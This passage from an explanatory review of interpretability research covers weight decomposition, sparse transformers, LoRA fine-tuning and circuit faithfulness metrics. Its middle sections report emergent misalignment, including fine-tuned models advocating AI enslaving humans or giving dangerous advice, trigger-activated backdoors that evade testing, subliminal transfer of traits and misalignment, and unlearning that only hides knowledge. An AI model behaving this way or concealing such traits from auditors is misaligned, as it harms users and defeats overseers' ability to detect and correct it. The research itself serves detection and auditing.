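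Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, adapted the method to attention by giving the importance network access to other positions in the text. In a two-layer transformer trained on an induction task, they recovered the expected two-step circuit. One piece was enough for each query and key matrix and for the first layer's value matrix. The second layer's value matrix needed 11 pieces, probably because it has to carry the identity of one token out of 128.

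They also decomposed GPT-2 small using just two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. Three of the pieces were in the first MLP layer and active only on parts of the athletes' names. Suppressing these pieces' directions in the original model made the correct sport much less likely. The model could still name Tiger Woods as the most famous athlete in golf, so the change affected only the step from athlete to sport.

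Christensen and Smith suggest that some facts may originate in the first MLP layer, earlier than Meng and colleagues had placed them. The evidence is also consistent with the first layer only recognising the name and later layers supplying the sport, since suppressing that recognition would also lower the sport's probability.

### Searching for the worst case

Random removals turned out to be too weak a test for larger models. In the cheating decomposition above, drawing the strengths of A, B and D at random gives an average squared error of about 1.3, but the worst choice of strengths gives 9. With thousands of pieces, a random draw will almost never find the worst combination.

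*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, May 2026) therefore introduced adversarial parameter decomposition. This method uses gradients to search for the values of r_c that damage the output most, then trains the pieces and the importance network to withstand them. It also keeps the random removals, so that training doesn't concentrate only on extreme cases.

A second weakness of rank-one pieces is that a single piece can contain two unrelated mechanisms. The researchers saw pieces that did one job when v · x was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative, like the two poles of a Qwen neuron. Splitting such a piece doesn't reduce the importance loss, because one half or the other is needed as often as the whole was.

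The researchers added a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of positions at which a piece is needed. Ignoring a constant factor, the penalty for a piece with an importance of 1 at n positions is n · log₂(1 + n). One piece needed at 8 positions adds 25.4, while two pieces, each needed at 4 positions, add 18.6 in total, so training favours the split. The researchers describe this penalty as a choice that worked well enough and say the field lacks a principled measure of how simple a piece is.

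### A language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq's team applied the method to a language model with four layers and 28 million weights, not counting its embedding. They decomposed all 24 matrices in the attention and MLP layers. Of the 38,912 pieces available, 9,972 remained in use, and an average of 205 were needed per token.

The decomposition reduces the number of pieces needed per token, but the full description is about as large as the weights it replaces. Each piece consists of 1,536 to 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, and all the pieces together contain between 15 and 38 million numbers.

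The next table shows how well the pieces reproduce the model. Its last column gives the share of the original model's training after which that model had reached the same loss:

| Weights used | Loss on new text | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

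Small differences in loss can represent a large share of training, because most of training goes into small improvements. The pieces labelled as needed predict text about as well as the model did after an eighth of its training. When a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features replaced one layer of GPT-4, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as it would have after 10% of its training, though the two models may not have used their training equally efficiently.

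The results are much less reassuring in the worst case, when the opponent searches for a harmful combination of supposedly unneeded pieces to remove. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so removing these pieces can do more harm than replacing the model with random guessing.

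Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this but argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. In a network with superposition, mechanisms that an input doesn't use still interfere slightly. Suppose 100 of these mechanisms each add either 0.1 or −0.1 to an activation, and their effects cancel. An opponent who removes only the negative ones raises the activation by 5, although none of the 100 mattered in the intact model. To limit this when they evaluate a decomposition, the researchers make the opponent use the same removals for a whole batch of text. They don't know how much robustness is enough.

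### Are these the right pieces?

Bushnaq's team tested whether the method splits general pieces into specific ones, as sparse autoencoders do with features, by allowing it between half and four times as many pieces. It used 6,500 to 7,000 each time (the team counted pieces in use slightly differently for this test), whereas the number of features in transcoders grew almost in proportion to the number allowed. An invented specialist piece would usually do harm on inputs that other pieces should handle, so there is little benefit in creating one.

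However, runs with different random starting points can find the same number of pieces but not the same pieces. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) cites a comparison of complete decompositions of this model from different starting points. The average similarity between a piece's vector and its best match in another decomposition was only about 0.5, where 1 means the same direction.

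The researchers tested whether the pieces were interpretable by showing a language model several texts that needed a given piece and one that didn't, and asking it to find the odd one out. The pieces did about as well as ordinary transcoder features, as long as the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. The decomposition also needed fewer active units than transcoders for the same rise in loss. That advantage disappeared when both methods were trained on the same objective, although the pieces performed better on objectives they hadn't been trained on.

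### Attention across several heads

The clearest gain over transcoders is in attention. Because a piece belongs to a whole query or key matrix, it can act in several heads at once. For one head, the score between the current position's vector x_d and an earlier position's vector x_s is a sum over pairs of query pieces c and key pieces k:

score = Σ_(c,k) (v_c · x_d) · (u_c · u_k) · (v_k · x_s)

This is the query–key product described earlier, divided into separate contributions. The first factor measures how strongly the query piece matches the activity at the current position, and the last measures the same for the key piece at the earlier position. The middle factor sets how strongly the two pieces interact, which in this model also depends on the distance between the positions.

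The second layer uses only 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces. One pair interacts most strongly over short distances and is needed on nearly every token. Removing its query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while removing any other query piece made no visible difference. A researcher who studied only the layer's most obvious previous-token head would have missed the same mechanism in the other heads.

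The same query piece also interacts with a key piece for punctuation, line breaks and a few common words. This second pair tends to act over longer distances and makes several heads attend to the last boundary in the text. This information could help the model close a bracket or continue a list, but Bushnaq and colleagues did not trace how later layers use it.

Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" and interacts with key pieces for "it" and "there". Together they detect phrases like "there is" and "it seems", but they can also wrongly direct attention from a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

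### Six pieces or 150?

The model predicts "her" as the next word after "The princess lost" with a probability of 0.586. To find the pieces responsible, the researchers reduced the importances as far as they could while keeping this prediction. When they did this without an opponent, six pieces remained, forming two easily understood routes.

On one route, pieces in the first MLP layer respond to "princess", and attention in the last layer carries information about gender to the position of "lost". On the other, pieces in the third MLP layer respond to the verb and make a pronoun like "her" more likely. Used alone, the six pieces raise the probability of "her" to 0.895, which suggests that the remaining pieces lower it.

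But the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005 when an opponent could bring back any of the discarded pieces at any strength. The six pieces promote "her" but don't suppress the mechanisms that would promote other words. A search that included the opponent kept 150 pieces, and even then the probability fell to 0.443 in the worst case. The researchers didn't try to explain all 150.

The short routes still contain information about the model. Removing one piece of the gender route from the original model changed its top prediction to "his". For "The prince lost", a search without an opponent also found six pieces, and applying those six to the princess sentence gave "his". The male pronoun may therefore be the model's default, which the piece for "princess" overrides. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits, like the six-piece one, are too small because the searches that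 found them tested only one way of removing everything else.

A second example shows layers working in sequence. After "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547, and the search with an opponent kept 158 pieces. Attention in the second layer brings information about the open bracket to "v", which helps the third layer's attention locate the bracket itself. Without the third layer's contribution, the model still predicted a closing bracket but no longer matched it to the open one. The probability of ">" fell to 0.02, and that of ")" rose from 0.079 to 0.279.

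The connections in these graphs are computed from gradients, so they estimate how strongly one piece influences another on one prompt. They don't give the function that connects the two, so nobody could compute the model's output from the graph alone. The researchers call their explanations incomplete for this reason.

### Changing a piece by hand

If a piece reads one thing and writes another, researchers can change what it writes and leave the rest unchanged. Bushnaq's team chose a piece that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" but not on ordinary colons. They replaced its output vector, u, with a multiple of the unembedding direction for the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

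Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes this as "brain surgery" on the model and says that the side effects were similar to those of fine-tuning, though a gap in performance remained. The detailed results favour fine-tuning more than this summary suggests. With 947 training examples, LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, had fewer side effects than the manual edit, both near the emoticons and in other text. With 10 examples, LoRA had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more elsewhere. The researchers say they picked this task because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to emoticons.

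### Decomposing only what matters

Fully decomposing a model takes a lot of compute, and many questions concern only one behaviour. Christensen and Smith decomposed a model using a few chosen sentences. This takes less compute, but the pieces are partly arbitrary because the sentences don't determine what each piece does on other text. Removing a piece can therefore have unexpected side effects.

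In July 2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey proposed training on two streams of text, one target and one general. A catch-all matrix holds whatever the pieces leave out. On target text, the opponent can remove this matrix, so the pieces must explain the model's behaviour without it. On general text, the matrix stays in place and the method penalises every piece that is needed, which discourages pieces that interfere with unrelated text.

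After checks on toy networks and on two short lines of Python code, they applied this to CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, in the same four-layer model. It took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 pieces. A model made of these pieces alone stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, but the divergence was at least 2 on every other language tested. On English text, it tended to predict "the" repeatedly.

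They then moved to a model with 12 layers and 85 million weights outside its embedding. Python programmers usually import numpy as "np" and pandas as "pd", and the model had memorised both short names. The method found 248 pieces for the two import lines. Removing the pieces specific to one library erased that library's short name and left the model's behaviour on other text almost unchanged. When the researchers left out the general text, removing the resulting pieces had heavy side effects.

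In a harder test, Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped the output directions of two pairs of pieces. The model then imported numpy as "pd" and pandas as "np", including in ordinary code. This is better evidence than another successful removal would be, because training had never rewarded the pieces for working after a swap, and Vigouroux and Sharkey tried no other pairs. The result doesn't rule out that swaps in other layers would work too, a possibility Hase and colleagues raised for edited facts. Short memorised phrases are also easy targets, and Vigouroux and Sharkey expect knowledge about the world to be harder to edit.

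### Tying pieces to features

The opponent and the importance network both learn from the model's final output. In a deep model, that signal has to pass back through many layers to reach the matrix being split. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) proposed a more local method. It trains something like a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations and pairs each feature with one rank-one piece of a weight matrix. Each active feature switches on its piece, and the active pieces together must reproduce the matrix's output.

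They tested one matrix in each of three models, the largest of which was Qwen-3-8B. In Gemma-2-2B, a language model picked the odd one out of five texts 62% of the time for their pieces, but only 20% of the time, no better than chance, for pieces from the adversarial method. Adding the local loss to the adversarial method narrowed this gap but did not close it.

The method also found pieces that match known steps in the Mary and John circuit. A piece in a duplicate-token head and another in an induction head both feed an S-inhibition head, as Wang and colleagues had described.

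Cao and colleagues leave out the adversarial method's separate losses for matching the weights and for withstanding removals, because they found that these had mixed or negative effects. They also show that a transcoder is a special case of their method. Their pieces may be easier to read, but they have less protection against the problem that first led researchers to decompose weights. In another 2026 proposal, sparse weight decomposition, Yan and colleagues look for sparse representations of the weights from which to extract circuits. Cao and colleagues consider its interpretability limited.

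### Training with most weights at zero

A different approach is to train a model whose weights are easier to read from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix would have about 1,000 connections instead of a million, an average of one per row.

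With so few connections, a network can't easily spread a concept over many neurons, because each neuron would need its own connections to the rest of the network. Bricken and colleagues had tried limiting how many neurons could be active at once, but the neurons still had mixed meanings. Gao's team limited the connections instead and put a milder limit on activations.

They trained the models on Python code and tested them on simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do it with everything else held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on general code.

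The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening mark, one detecting any quotation mark and the other distinguishing single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark. Removing these connections makes the model fail at the task.

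A sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability. For a fixed number of non-zero weights, larger models gave a better balance between ability and readable circuits, but the researchers couldn't keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also trained sparse models connected to an existing ordinary model, so that the sparse models could help explain it, but they call those results preliminary.

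Even when chosen tasks have small circuits, most of a model's weights may lack a simple explanation. In a July 2026 count, between 12% and 31% of a sparse transformer's weights had one short description that was sufficient to account for them.

### The distance to frontier models

The language model that Bushnaq's team decomposed was still the largest anyone had completely decomposed when Vigouroux and Sharkey wrote in July 2026. A model with a trillion weights would be about 36,000 times larger. Cao and colleagues worked on a model with 8 billion weights but decomposed only one of its roughly 250 matrices.

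The importance network and the opponent add to the compute that the pieces require. For the 28-million-weight model, the importance network has eight layers, and its published dimensions imply about half a billion weights. It has to score every piece at every position, and the opponent requires several more runs of the model for each batch of text. Targeted recovery avoids much of this compute, but only for behaviour that someone has already chosen to examine.

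Checking the result also becomes harder. In toy networks, researchers knew the correct mechanisms and could see at once when a method had missed one, which is how they found the faults in the first version. Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that researchers have no such known answer to guide their work on a frontier model.

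## How small changes to the weights alter broad behaviour

Vigouroux and Sharkey could remove a memorised name with few side effects because their method penalised pieces of the weights that affected other text. Ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. Its examples may cover only one subject, and the loss doesn't measure how the model's answers change on other subjects.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

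Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation, which Hu and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). The method leaves each original weight matrix W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

W′ = W + BA

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B has 4,096 rows but only r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. The number r is the rank. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), which uses a rank of 8, gives the count of trained numbers as r times the sum of the matrix's inputs and outputs:

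| What training adjusts | Numbers | Share of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| B and A at rank 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% |
| B and A at rank 8 | 65,536 | 0.4% |
| The whole matrix | 16,777,216 | 100% |

Training adjusts few numbers, but adding BA changes nearly all 16.8 million weights. At rank 1, BA has the same form as the pieces in parameter decomposition, so for an input x it adds (A · x) B to the matrix's output.

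ROME's edits also have this form, but its formula sets the equivalent of A to affect other text as little as possible. Gradient training on one subject does not minimise effects on other text. Suppose, for illustration, that A · x is 2 on medical questions and 1.5 on financial ones. An adapter trained only on medical answers would then add the same vector on financial questions, at three quarters of the strength.

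### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 short exchanges in which a user asked for help with code and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards, in conversations that had nothing to do with code, the model sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice to a user who said they were bored.

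On eight questions that the researchers selected, about 20% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, meaning that they expressed harmful aims or gave harmful advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%, so the 20% figure partly reflects the choice of questions.

Control models helped narrow down the cause of the misalignment. One was fine-tuned on secure code and stayed aligned, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause it. Another was fine-tuned on the same insecure code, but the users in its training data had asked for the flaws for a computer security class. It also stayed aligned, although it had learned to write equally unsafe programs, so the insecure code can't be the whole cause. It seems to matter that the answers used to train the misaligned model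 harmed users who had asked for ordinary help.

A third control model, which learned to comply with harmful requests, gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions much less often than the insecure-code model did. Losing the habit of refusing therefore does not fully explain emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. Its other answers became misaligned only when the trigger was present, so tests without the trigger would not have revealed the problem.

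### One direction for many subjects

GPT-4o's weights aren't public, so researchers needed smaller models to look for the mechanism in. In June 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced them in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by training on bad medical, risky financial and dangerous sports advice. The effect appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights. It also appeared with full fine-tuning, so it doesn't depend on low-rank adapters.

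A single rank-one adapter was enough to cause it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with about 14 billion weights. One added vector can therefore influence answers on many subjects. Turner and colleagues also found that the adapter changed abruptly partway through training, which corresponded to an abrupt change in the model's behaviour.

*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, a companion study by the same group, compared models trained on different harmful examples. The researchers took the difference between a model's average activations on misaligned and aligned answers to get a single direction in the residual stream. Removing this direction greatly reduced misalignment, even in models with higher-rank adapters and models trained on other subjects, so the different training sets had led to much the same internal change.

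They also studied a version with nine rank-one adapters. Each adapter's A · x is one number per token, which makes it easy to see where the adapter is active. Six of the adapters contributed to general misalignment, and two contributed mainly to bad answers on the training subject.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also from June 2025, suggests what the broad part might represent. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after harmful fine-tuning. Several features that had become more active seemed to represent kinds of character. The most influential, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally dubious people when the model processed ordinary text. Adding this feature's direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it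 from a misaligned model's activations made such answers less common. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its normal behaviour.

The interventions show that the direction influences behaviour, but "persona" is only the researchers' label, based on the texts that activate it most.

### Why the narrow lesson spreads

The persona results support the idea that the behaviour spreads because training changes what kind of writer the model imitates. To predict text by many different writers, a model has to represent what kind of person is writing. An assistant that secretly gives users flawed code resembles some of these writers more than others, so training can fit the examples by making the model write more like those writers. This explains the security-class control well, because giving students the flawed code they asked for doesn't suggest a malicious writer.

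*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* addresses why training a model to write insecure code or give bad medical advice also changes its behaviour on other subjects. To train a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, the researchers had to penalise changes to its answers on other subjects. The general solution, in which the model behaves badly on other subjects too, reached a lower training loss than the narrow one for the same size of weight change and was less sensitive to small disturbances.

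A small calculation shows how gradients could favour the general solution. Suppose fine-tuning can adjust two strengths, g for a general tendency to harm and n for a tendency to give bad medical advice. The logit of a harmful medical answer rises by 3g + n, with g weighted more heavily because pretraining has already made the general tendency influential. If both start at zero, training changes g three times as fast as n. When the logit has risen by 3, g is 0.9 and n is 0.3, and the logit of harmful answers on other subjects has risen by 2.7. Changing n alone would leave those subjects unaffected, but n would have to reach 3, making the squared size of the change 9 instead of 0.9.

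Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for training schedules that would lead to a narrower change in behaviour. They found no strong run that kept the model better aligned on other questions while fitting the training examples equally well. They also measured how fine-tuning shifted the model's activations, and found that the shifts on training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with those on unrelated test prompts. We would expect both results if the change that is easiest for training to make is one shared across both kinds of prompt, although a search over schedules for a single fine-tuning task can't show that training could never reach a narrow solution.

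Interference from superposition may also contribute to these side effects, but it doesn't explain their main pattern well. If the direction for insecure code happened to overlap with directions for other things, strengthening it would affect them too. But accidental overlaps should produce assorted side effects that differ between models and training sets. The observed side effects share a theme and recur after training on code, medicine and finance.

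The persona and efficiency accounts are compatible, since the first concerns what the general direction represents and the second concerns why training uses it. Neither yet explains why the general direction is so much more efficient. The 3 in the calculation above was an assumption, and nobody has derived the real figure from the pretraining data.

### A preference hidden in numbers

In emergent misalignment, a reader could notice that the training examples are harmful. In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues found a case, which they called subliminal learning, where the examples appear unrelated to the behaviour they produce.

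*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a procedure in which researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with, for example, cats, and then have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They fine-tune a "student" model on these continuations, which never mention the trait. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

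In one of Cloud's experiments, GPT-4.1 nano named the owl as its favourite animal in 12% of answers before training on numbers generated by an owl-loving teacher model, and in over 60% afterwards. Misalignment could pass between models in the same way, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with sinister associations. The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student were different models. According to Bored Panda's *Scientists Taught AI To Love Owls, Then Discovered Something Disturbing*, transfer generally required the two to share their starting weights or to have base models that behaved alike. *Nature* published the study in April 2026.

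The transfer failed between different models, which suggests that the numbers carry information about the teacher's weights that helps only a student whose weights work the same way. If the numbers contained a coded message about owls, any capable model should have been able to learn it.

### One step towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a result about why shared weights matter. Suppose the teacher differs from the student's starting point by a small weight change Δ_T, which increased its liking for owls. Let J be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each output for the number prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. With a squared-error loss, one gradient step that narrows this gap changes the student's weights by

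Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T

where the learning rate η absorbs any constant factors. To see whether the student moves towards the teacher, take the dot product of the two changes:

Δ_S · Δ_T = η ‖JΔ_T‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so a small enough step never takes the student away from the teacher. If the number outputs differ at all, the step has some component in the teacher's direction. Because the teacher's change was a gradient step towards liking owls, the student's step can't reduce the student's liking for them, ignoring effects much smaller than the step.

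With two weights, all of this fits in a few lines. Suppose the number output changes by w₁ + 2w₂ and the liking for owls by 2w₁ + w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the changes to the weights. The teacher's step is (0.2, 0.1), so its liking for owls rises by 0.5 and its number output by 0.4. A student that trains on the numbers with η = 0.1 takes the step

0.1 × 0.4 × (1, 2) = (0.04, 0.08)

Its liking for owls rises by 2 × 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.16, although no owl appeared in its training.

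In a student with different starting weights, the number output might instead change by w₁ − 2w₂. The same gap of 0.4 would then produce the step (0.04, −0.08), and the effect on owls would be 0.08 − 0.08 = 0. With other starting weights, the effect could be negative.

Cloud and colleagues ran a cleaner test than the one involving a chatbot's favourite animal, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They gave this network, the teacher, extra outputs unrelated to digits. A student with the same starting weights learned only to copy those extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it classified over half of real digits correctly. A student with different starting weights did not benefit in this way.

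The proof covers one small step, and real fine-tuning takes many. It also doesn't directly apply to the animal experiments, because an instruction in the prompt leaves the teacher's weights unchanged, so there is no Δ_T for the student to move towards. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that an instruction to love owls acts on the activations much like a steering vector, which is a fixed vector that researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. In this account, a student trained on the resulting text adjusts its weights until it produces a similar shift by itself.

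The experiments extended this to teachers steered with an actual vector. The students' later activations always shifted in the same direction as the teacher's, more than they did towards a random vector or one for a different trait. But the trait didn't always show in what the students wrote, so a student whose answers look normal may still have acquired its teacher's internal shift.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect in language models to low-rank fine-tuning. Results from OpenAI's models can't settle whether this is right, because the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Cloud's digit network shows that a student can learn from unrelated outputs without low-rank fine-tuning, but that student copied exact output values, which carry far more information than a list of sampled numbers. It is not known how common the effect would be in chatbots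 without low-rank fine-tuning.

### Finding a trained behaviour in the weights

Reading the training data would not reveal the owl, so an auditor may have to examine the model. If the original weights are available, the auditor can subtract them from the fine-tuned ones. *Watch the Weights* splits this change in weights into rank-one pieces, ordered by size. The largest pieces correspond to newly acquired behaviours, and the method can flag when a model's activations point along these pieces. On models with backdoors (behaviours that appear only with a secret trigger), it stopped up to 100% of attacks and gave false alarms in fewer than 1.2% of harmless cases.

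Shone and Dunlap looked for the changes in individual neurons by comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They used models that researchers had deliberately given a backdoor, emergent misalignment or a subliminally learned trait, so they knew what an auditor ought to find. Fine-tuning had mostly reused functions that the neurons had from pretraining. Their auditing methods could find the trained behaviours from the weights, and the neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours.

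Fine-tuning's reuse of existing functions makes auditing easier, because a description of a neuron in the original model remains useful afterwards. Auditors can look for familiar functions that have become stronger or now respond to something else. This reuse also fits the persona account, in which harmful examples strengthen a kind of character the model had already learned to imitate.

*exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a LessWrong post, tests the idea further by letting fine-tuning only reuse what the model already has. It uses the emoticon task that Bushnaq and colleagues had used, but training may only change the strength of a few existing weight pieces. Training can therefore amplify, suppress or reverse a mechanism but can't add a new one. A behaviour that a model can't learn under this restriction would need something new, or at least pieces outside the chosen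 few.

Success on deliberately altered models may overstate how well auditing works on normally trained ones. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples of one kind can leave an unusually clear trace, whereas a developer's normal training mixes many tasks and changes many behaviours at once. An auditor would have to find an unwanted behaviour among all those changes without knowing beforehand that it was there.

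### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Developers also fine-tune models to remove behaviour. In unlearning, they try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model while keeping its other abilities. Shone and Dunlap examined 23 public models that had been trained to unlearn knowledge about cyberattacks. The models seemed to have forgotten it, as their scores on a standard multiple-choice test fell towards chance, while their general performance held up.

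Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge more than remove it. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that, by another measure, 14 of the 23 models still favoured the correct answer on most questions the original model had got right. The study did not test whether any of these models could help someone carry out an attack, and it did not cover Anthropic's commercial models.

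Training can lower a model's test score by interfering with its answers, which may take a much smaller change than removing everything the answers depend on. Knowledge about cyberattacks is also connected to ordinary knowledge about computers, so a method that really removed it would damage related abilities and might do worse on current tests. Shone and Dunlap suggest keeping dangerous information separate right from the start of training, since a finished model may be unable to forget it completely.

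### What was predictable

Nobody predicted emergent misalignment from the weights or the training data. Betley's team found it while studying something else. Before publishing, the team asked other researchers, who rated the actual results highly unexpected, to judge how surprising various possible results would be. Researchers found the shared direction and the persona features later, in models that were already misaligned.

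Subliminal learning is somewhat easier to anticipate. Before training, a developer can check whether the student shares its starting weights with the model that wrote the data, and be more cautious if it does. For steered teachers, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* gives a rough guide to which traits will show. The more effectively a vector changed the model's behaviour when added to its activations, the more strongly the trait tended to appear in the student. This test needs no fine-tuning, but someone must know which trait to test for.

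Zhang and colleagues found that a model's activations on a test question before harmful fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. The original model therefore contains some information about where emergent misalignment will be worst. But fitting such a predictor requires alignment scores from a model after the harmful fine-tuning, and nobody had a reason to collect these before Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident.

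## How explanations are tested, and how much they cover

An accurate explanation of a model should help people anticipate surprises like emergent misalignment. Researchers can test an explanation by ablating every part of the model it leaves out and checking whether the remaining parts still reproduce the model's output. They can repeat the test with an adversary choosing what to remove. They can also check whether the explanation predicts behaviour on new inputs, does better than chance, and helps them change the model as intended.

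### One circuit, several scores

The most common test measures faithfulness, or how closely an explanation matches what the network really computes. For the circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John, the score is

faithfulness = 100% × margin of the circuit alone / margin of the full model

where the margin is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. A score of 100% means that the circuit favours the right name as strongly as the model does, and a negative score means that it favours the wrong one.

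Ablating a part means replacing its output, and the choice of replacement affects the score. For example, suppose the full model's margin is 4, with 3 coming from the circuit and 1 from a head outside it. The same head contributes 0.6 on average over many similar sentences, and −0.8 on one sentence with other names.

| Replacement for the head's output | Margin | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | 75% |
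| Its average over similar sentences | 3.6 | 90% |
| Its value from the other sentence | 2.2 | 55% |

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested how much such choices affect the score of the real circuit, which Wang and colleagues had measured at 87%. Substituting values from other sentences gave lower scores than substituting averages. Cutting individual connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100% in the version closest to Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit. Other combinations of settings gave scores below 0%.

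A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether the margins are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose the full model's margins on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the margins first gives a faithfulness of 100%, but averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. In the real data, a few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's margin is close to zero.

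To see which ablation was right, Miller and colleagues used transformers whose weights come from a compiled program instead of training, so that the correct circuit is known. One of them computes what share of the characters so far are "x". Its attention head uses one connection only to learn each character's position, which is the same in every text. Replacing that connection's value with its value from another text changes nothing, so the circuit doesn't need the connection under this ablation. Setting the value to zero removes the position information, so the circuit needs the connection under zero ablation. An earlier comparison had given three automatic search methods lower scores because it judged them against the zero-ablation circuit, although they searched with values from other texts. All three recovered the correct circuit perfectly when they were judged against the one that matched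 their own ablation and two of them were adapted to work on connections.

The choice of ablation therefore partly defines the task a circuit has to explain. With zero ablation, the Mary and John circuit would have to include whatever makes the model output a name at all. Averages over similar sentences preserve that part of the computation, so Wang's circuit doesn't explain why the model outputs a name.

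All these scores come from removing everything outside the circuit at once. Searching for the removals that do the most damage is a harder test. The decomposition of a four-layer language model by Bushnaq and colleagues withstood only a short search of this kind. After 20 steps, the damaged model's text still made some sense.

### Comparison with chance

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis tested so many places in its brain that some had signals that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. If a researcher tests 10,000 places and accepts a 5% risk of error at each, about 500 will appear significant by chance.

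*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, after replacing its weights with random numbers. A simple classifier trained on the random network's activations could still partly separate positive from negative film reviews. The reviews' words affect the activations even in a random network, so the classifier had found information that the network passed on but had never learned to use. As with the autoencoders trained on random transformers, a good score means little until it is compared with the same method's score on a randomised copy of the network. In the paper's tests of classifiers, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

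Circuits need to be compared instead with other circuits from the same model. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) applied three strict tests to six published circuits. The first checks whether the circuit does better than the full model about as often as it does worse. The second checks whether, once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains is unrelated to the full model's. The third checks whether every connection in the circuit matters more than one added at random.

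| Circuit | Matches the model | Leaves nothing relevant outside | Has no unnecessary connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Induction, in a small transformer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Variable names in code documentation, in a small transformer | No | No | Yes |
| Mary and John, in GPT-2 small | No | No | No |
| Choosing a later year, in GPT-2 small | No | No | No |

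The last circuit completes phrases like "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. About half of its connections, and about a fifth of those in the Mary and John circuit, could be removed without any loss of faithfulness.

Both GPT-2 circuits did much better in a comparison with random circuits, and were significantly more faithful than random circuits that kept 90% of the model's connections. The researchers had therefore found parts of the model that matter for the task, even though they were wrong in places about which parts to include.

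### 45,000 readings of one small network

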